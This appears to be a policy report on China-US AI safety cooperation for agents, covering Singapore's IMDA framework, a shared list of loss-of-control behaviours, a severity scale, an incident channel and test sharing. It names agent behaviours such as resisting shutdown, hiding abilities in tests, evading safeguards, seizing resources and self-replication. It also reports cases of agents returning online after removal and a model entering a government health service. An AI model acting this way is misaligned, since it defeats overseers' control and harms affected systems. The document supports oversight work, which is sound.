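Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has already written guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, and both Chinese and Western companies use it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May. More than 60 companies commented on the previous version, and the new one includes case studies from Tencent, Ant International, Google and Workday, as well as one on OpenClaw.

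IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide how to act. Most of its recommendations have a counterpart on each side:

| Singapore's framework | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and permissions | Strict permission control in TC260's July guide | Least privilege in NIST's catalogue |
| Four levels of human involvement | Three classes of decision in the Implementation Opinions | Human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act |
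| Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Confirmation of transfers and important deletions in AIIA's guide | Dual authorisation in NIST's catalogue |
| Identity management and activity logs | GB/Z 185 and the Cybersecurity Law | OAuth and Article 12 of the AI Act |

Suppose a Chinese company sells an office agent to a customer in Rotterdam. The agent may pay bills of up to €500 without asking but must ask about anything larger. In China, the company would describe the small payments as decisions the agent makes itself and the large ones as decisions that need the user's authorisation. IMDA's nearest level is "agent operates, human approves", which covers agents that ask only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The Dutch customer could use the same description to show how its staff oversee the agent, although neither country's regulator would have to accept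 it.

IMDA's levels don't map exactly onto the Chinese classes. The second Chinese class covers two IMDA levels, one where the agent asks permission at significant steps and one where it asks only at critical steps. A regulator who knew only the Chinese class wouldn't know how often the agent asks. IMDA's framework also has no equivalent of the capability thresholds in Western company frameworks, because it is written for deployers.

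IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, which would reveal a reviewer who approves everything within seconds. This recommendation improves on T/SIA 065 and the AI Act, which have no way to measure whether human approval works.

### A common list of loss-of-control behaviours

The easiest thing to share is a list of what agents do when they escape control, because much of it exists already.

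| Behaviour | China's Framework 3.0 | EU code | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing after a shutdown order | Reported case | Part of the definition of loss of control | Early sign to measure |
| Hiding abilities in a test | Reported case | Form of deception | Research priority |
| Getting around oversight or safeguards | Listed | Listed capability | Listed capability |
| Taking resources without permission | Listed | Partly covered by power-seeking | Listed capability |

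Self-replication could be a fifth entry, since the EU code and the Consensus both include it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests for it.

Engineers would have to define phrases such as "resisting shutdown" precisely. This one could mean that an agent rewrites the shutdown script, or only that a background job finishes saving a file. A usable entry might be "the agent starts a new action after an authorised stop command" or "a process the agent launched is still running 60 seconds after the command". The entry should also record whether a user had asked for the behaviour, because obeying a bad instruction is a different fault from ignoring a good one.

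The two governments would have to share very little sensitive information. Negotiators need definitions and a few worked examples, and many examples from the July incidents are already public. The governments also seem ready for this work. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

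One objection to a shared vocabulary is that Chinese standards mix human control of machines with state control of content. The list of risks in GB/T 45654 starts with content that violates "core socialist values", and the CAC supervises both online speech and agents. A Western government that recognised a Chinese AI safety standard as a whole could end up endorsing limits on political speech. Trump's opposition to global regulation is a weaker objection, because a shared vocabulary creates no duties.

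American officials also mix security with political content. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for how easily attackers could hijack agents built on them and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Fudan University notes that Bessent has said the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and spread them to the world. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a joint standard would be used to spread those values.

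A shared list can avoid this problem by covering only what agents do to permissions, stop commands, records and tests. TC260 lists refusing a user's instructions as a warning sign, but that entry would need rewriting because it also covers models that decline to write propaganda or explain how to build a bomb. The shared version should cover agents that refuse to stop or give up access, but not refusals to produce content. With that change, the list could probably be finished within months.

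### A shared severity scale

Officials who receive a report also need to know how serious the incident is, and the existing scales differ widely. At seven yuan to the dollar, California's catastrophic threshold for property damage is roughly 70 times the loss that puts an incident in China's highest grade. Neither threshold covers an agent that copies itself to a rented server and does nothing else.

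Nuclear safety has a better model. The International Nuclear Event Scale, which China and Western countries both use, has seven levels. It takes account of harm to people and the environment, but also of failed barriers and safety systems, so an event can get a rating even if nobody was hurt. A simple scale for agents could likewise give separate ratings for harm and control:

| Rating | Harm | Control |
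|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A safeguard blocked the attempt |
| 1 | Limited or reversible | The agent exceeded its authority but stopped when told |
| 2 | Large losses or injuries | The agent got around an attempt to stop it, but people regained control |
| 3 | Deaths or national disruption | Nobody can stop every copy |

The mailbox agent that deletes 6 million yuan worth of invoices and then obeys a stop command would get 2 for harm and 1 for control. OpenAI's agents in July would probably get 1 for harm and 2 for control, because they caused limited known damage but returned to the internet after the company had removed them. A single number would make the two cases look alike, although the first needs better backups and the second needs the test to be stopped.

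The two sides would have to share only the ratings and a short explanation. The harm rating should measure deaths, injuries, financial losses and outages. TC260's emergency guide also gives its highest level to AI misinformation that threatens national security, and Western governments are unlikely to accept a scale that lets officials rate speech in this way.

Companies may object because a high rating could frighten investors or help people suing them. Governments also tend to underrate their own incidents. Japan first put the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011 and raised it to 7, the maximum, a month later. To allow for this, early ratings could be provisional, and the country where the damage happened could publish its own. If a developer rates an incident 1 and the victim's government rates it 3, the gap is a reason to ask for evidence. This scale would be harder to agree on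 than the list, but officials could try it on old incidents first, where less is at stake.

### An incident warning channel

The governments have already agreed in principle on a channel, and the July break-in shows why it matters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In that time, a victim could easily have blamed a foreign intelligence service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company found no evidence that patient records were accessed. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have treated the intrusion as espionage. Tsinghua's Center for International Security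 and Strategy warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

EconoTimes reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. A useful first message could be quite short:

- when the activity started and whether it is still going on
- which networks or services it has reached
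- whether the sender thinks an agent is acting without instructions
- the internet addresses and accounts it is using
- whether the model's weights are public
- whom to call for the next 24 hours

None of this requires the sender to hand over the model or explain how the attack works.

The sender of a warning first has to know about the incident. The CAC should hear of serious harm within hours, but the clearest American duty is to report to California, so officials at the American end of the channel could learn of an incident late or not at all. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could start building trust and a framework while federal cooperation moves more slowly. That might speed up the reports, but a state office can't reassure Beijing about what American intelligence agencies are doing.

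The hardest objection is that governments may not trust each other's self-reports. A government could attack another country's network and then blame an escaped agent, or keep quiet about a real escape to protect a secret model. An interviewee in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the talks between the two countries rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The receiving country should therefore treat an alert as a claim to check. If the alert includes an address and a time, the country can look for them in its own logs. An alert also doesn't excuse the damage, so it gives a dishonest government less cover than it might seem to.

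Another difficulty is that Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people to share undisclosed software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the supplier of the affected product. If a Chinese laboratory's agent found such a flaw in a German hospital's software, the laboratory could warn the supplier but not the hospital. The channel would need an agreed exception, or at least a way for the CAC to pass on a warning without the technical details.

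A channel can also fail because nobody answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. Regular drills would help more than a high-profile launch. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe another possible exercise, based on a method from American intelligence work that they presented in Shanghai and Beijing. The method is for spotting early warning signs of loss of control, and teams on both sides could apply it to the same past case and compare their answers.

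A China–US channel would still leave out Europe, where many of the victims could be. The simplest remedy is for each government to promise to warn any affected country.

### Compatible agent identities

A Chinese shopping agent and a French seller could recognise each other without sharing a register, because GB/Z 185 and Western login systems both use credentials that computers can check cryptographically. The seller would need the Chinese registration provider's public key and an up-to-date list of revoked agents, but not the name of the agent's owner. That name could stay in China unless a court asked for it.

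Passports already work in a similar way. Through a directory run by the UN's aviation agency, countries including China and the United States share the keys that let a border officer check the chip in a foreign passport, without opening their citizen databases to each other. Chinese rules often require Chinese cryptographic algorithms, but this isn't a serious obstacle, because an IETF document from 2021 describes how to use them for secure web connections.

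European companies may object that a compulsory Chinese code would become a trade barrier. Privacy advocates will object that registration providers could learn which foreign services a person's agent uses. Both objections are weaker if sellers demand a verified identity only for payments and contracts, and can check a downloaded list of revoked agents instead of asking the provider about each visit.

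This proposal will probably succeed at least in part, because companies want their agents to buy things abroad. IMDA already mentions payment and shopping protocols from Alipay, OpenAI and Google side by side. But the proposal would do less than the others to prevent loss of control, because it wouldn't stop agents that use stolen credentials, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did.

### Mutual recognition of test results

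Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has suggested that countries recognise one another's test results. Some countries already do this for ordinary products. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an American laboratory can test telecoms equipment against European rules, and European authorities accept the result. Chinese and Western accreditation bodies also recognise each other's approval of testing laboratories in many fields.

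Those arrangements depend on compulsory tests with clear pass marks, and neither side yet has such tests for agents' behavior. But Chinese and Western researchers already use fairly similar methods, so the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could come first.

The Singapore Consensus recommends that test reports give the system's version, the environment, the task, how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what counted as success. A foreign regulator would need these details as well as the score. Without them, a German customer couldn't tell whether a Chinese "pass" covered an agent with the tools and access the customer plans to give it.

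The developer may refuse to reveal its model, and the evaluator may refuse to reveal its questions in case the developer trains on them. Casper and Mindermann describe a "double-blind" arrangement as a possible solution. The evaluator submits its tests to a secure system and gets the results without seeing the model's weights, and the developer doesn't learn exactly what the tests were. Such systems are technically possible, but somebody still has to build them and convince both governments that they have no back door.

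Open-weight models avoid much of the problem. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the UK's AISI could each download the same version of Kimi K3 and give it the same tools and 300 stop commands. If one finds 3 failures and the other 30, they can compare their test settings to look for the reason, without Moonshot's help. Repeating each other's tests is a more realistic first step than mutual recognition, which would first require common pass marks.

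### Test details that could help attackers

Some tests are too dangerous to share in full. A test of offensive cyber ability reveals which software flaws a model can exploit, and the prompts that get the best performance from it are almost instructions for an attack. A transcript of a successful attack would also help a foreign intelligence service judge how far ahead a laboratory is. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that omit sensitive details.

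The risk depends on what the tester hands over:

| Material | What it could reveal | Reasonable to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of stop commands, permissions and logs | Very little about attacking others | Yes, in full |
| A broad grade for cyber ability | Roughly how capable the model is | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| How testers set up a cyber test | How to get more out of a similar model | Only in part |
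| Working attacks and full transcripts | How to repeat the attack | No, except to the supplier that has to fix the flaw |

The tests that matter most for everyday agents are the least sensitive. A laboratory can publish exactly how it checks that a revoked password stops working, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. Sharing tests is harder for research models, where people most want to know whether a model that can break into networks would do so unprompted. For those tests, the governments may have to settle for being told that the test took place, who ran it and what the developer did about the result.

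### Export controls

Washington is trying to slow Chinese AI while it talks to Beijing about making AI safer. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the summit.

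American controls on chip exports directly affect safety work because tests need computing power. Ruling out rare failures takes tens of thousands of trials, and a Chinese evaluator with too few chips may be able to run only a few hundred. The controls also affect the AI talks between the two countries, and Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. An American official could answer that better chips would make Chinese models more dangerous as well as making tests more thorough, and that no treaty could ensure the chips were used only for testing.

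The governments can keep some safety work separate without settling this dispute. Bessent says that competition doesn't affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from the Chinese side that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Export law also offers a useful precedent. In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among 42 countries, added an exemption to their controls on hacking software that covers technical information shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. China isn't a member, but Washington could write a similar exemption for AI incident alerts and tests of stop commands, so that an engineer could warn a Chinese hospital without waiting for a licence.
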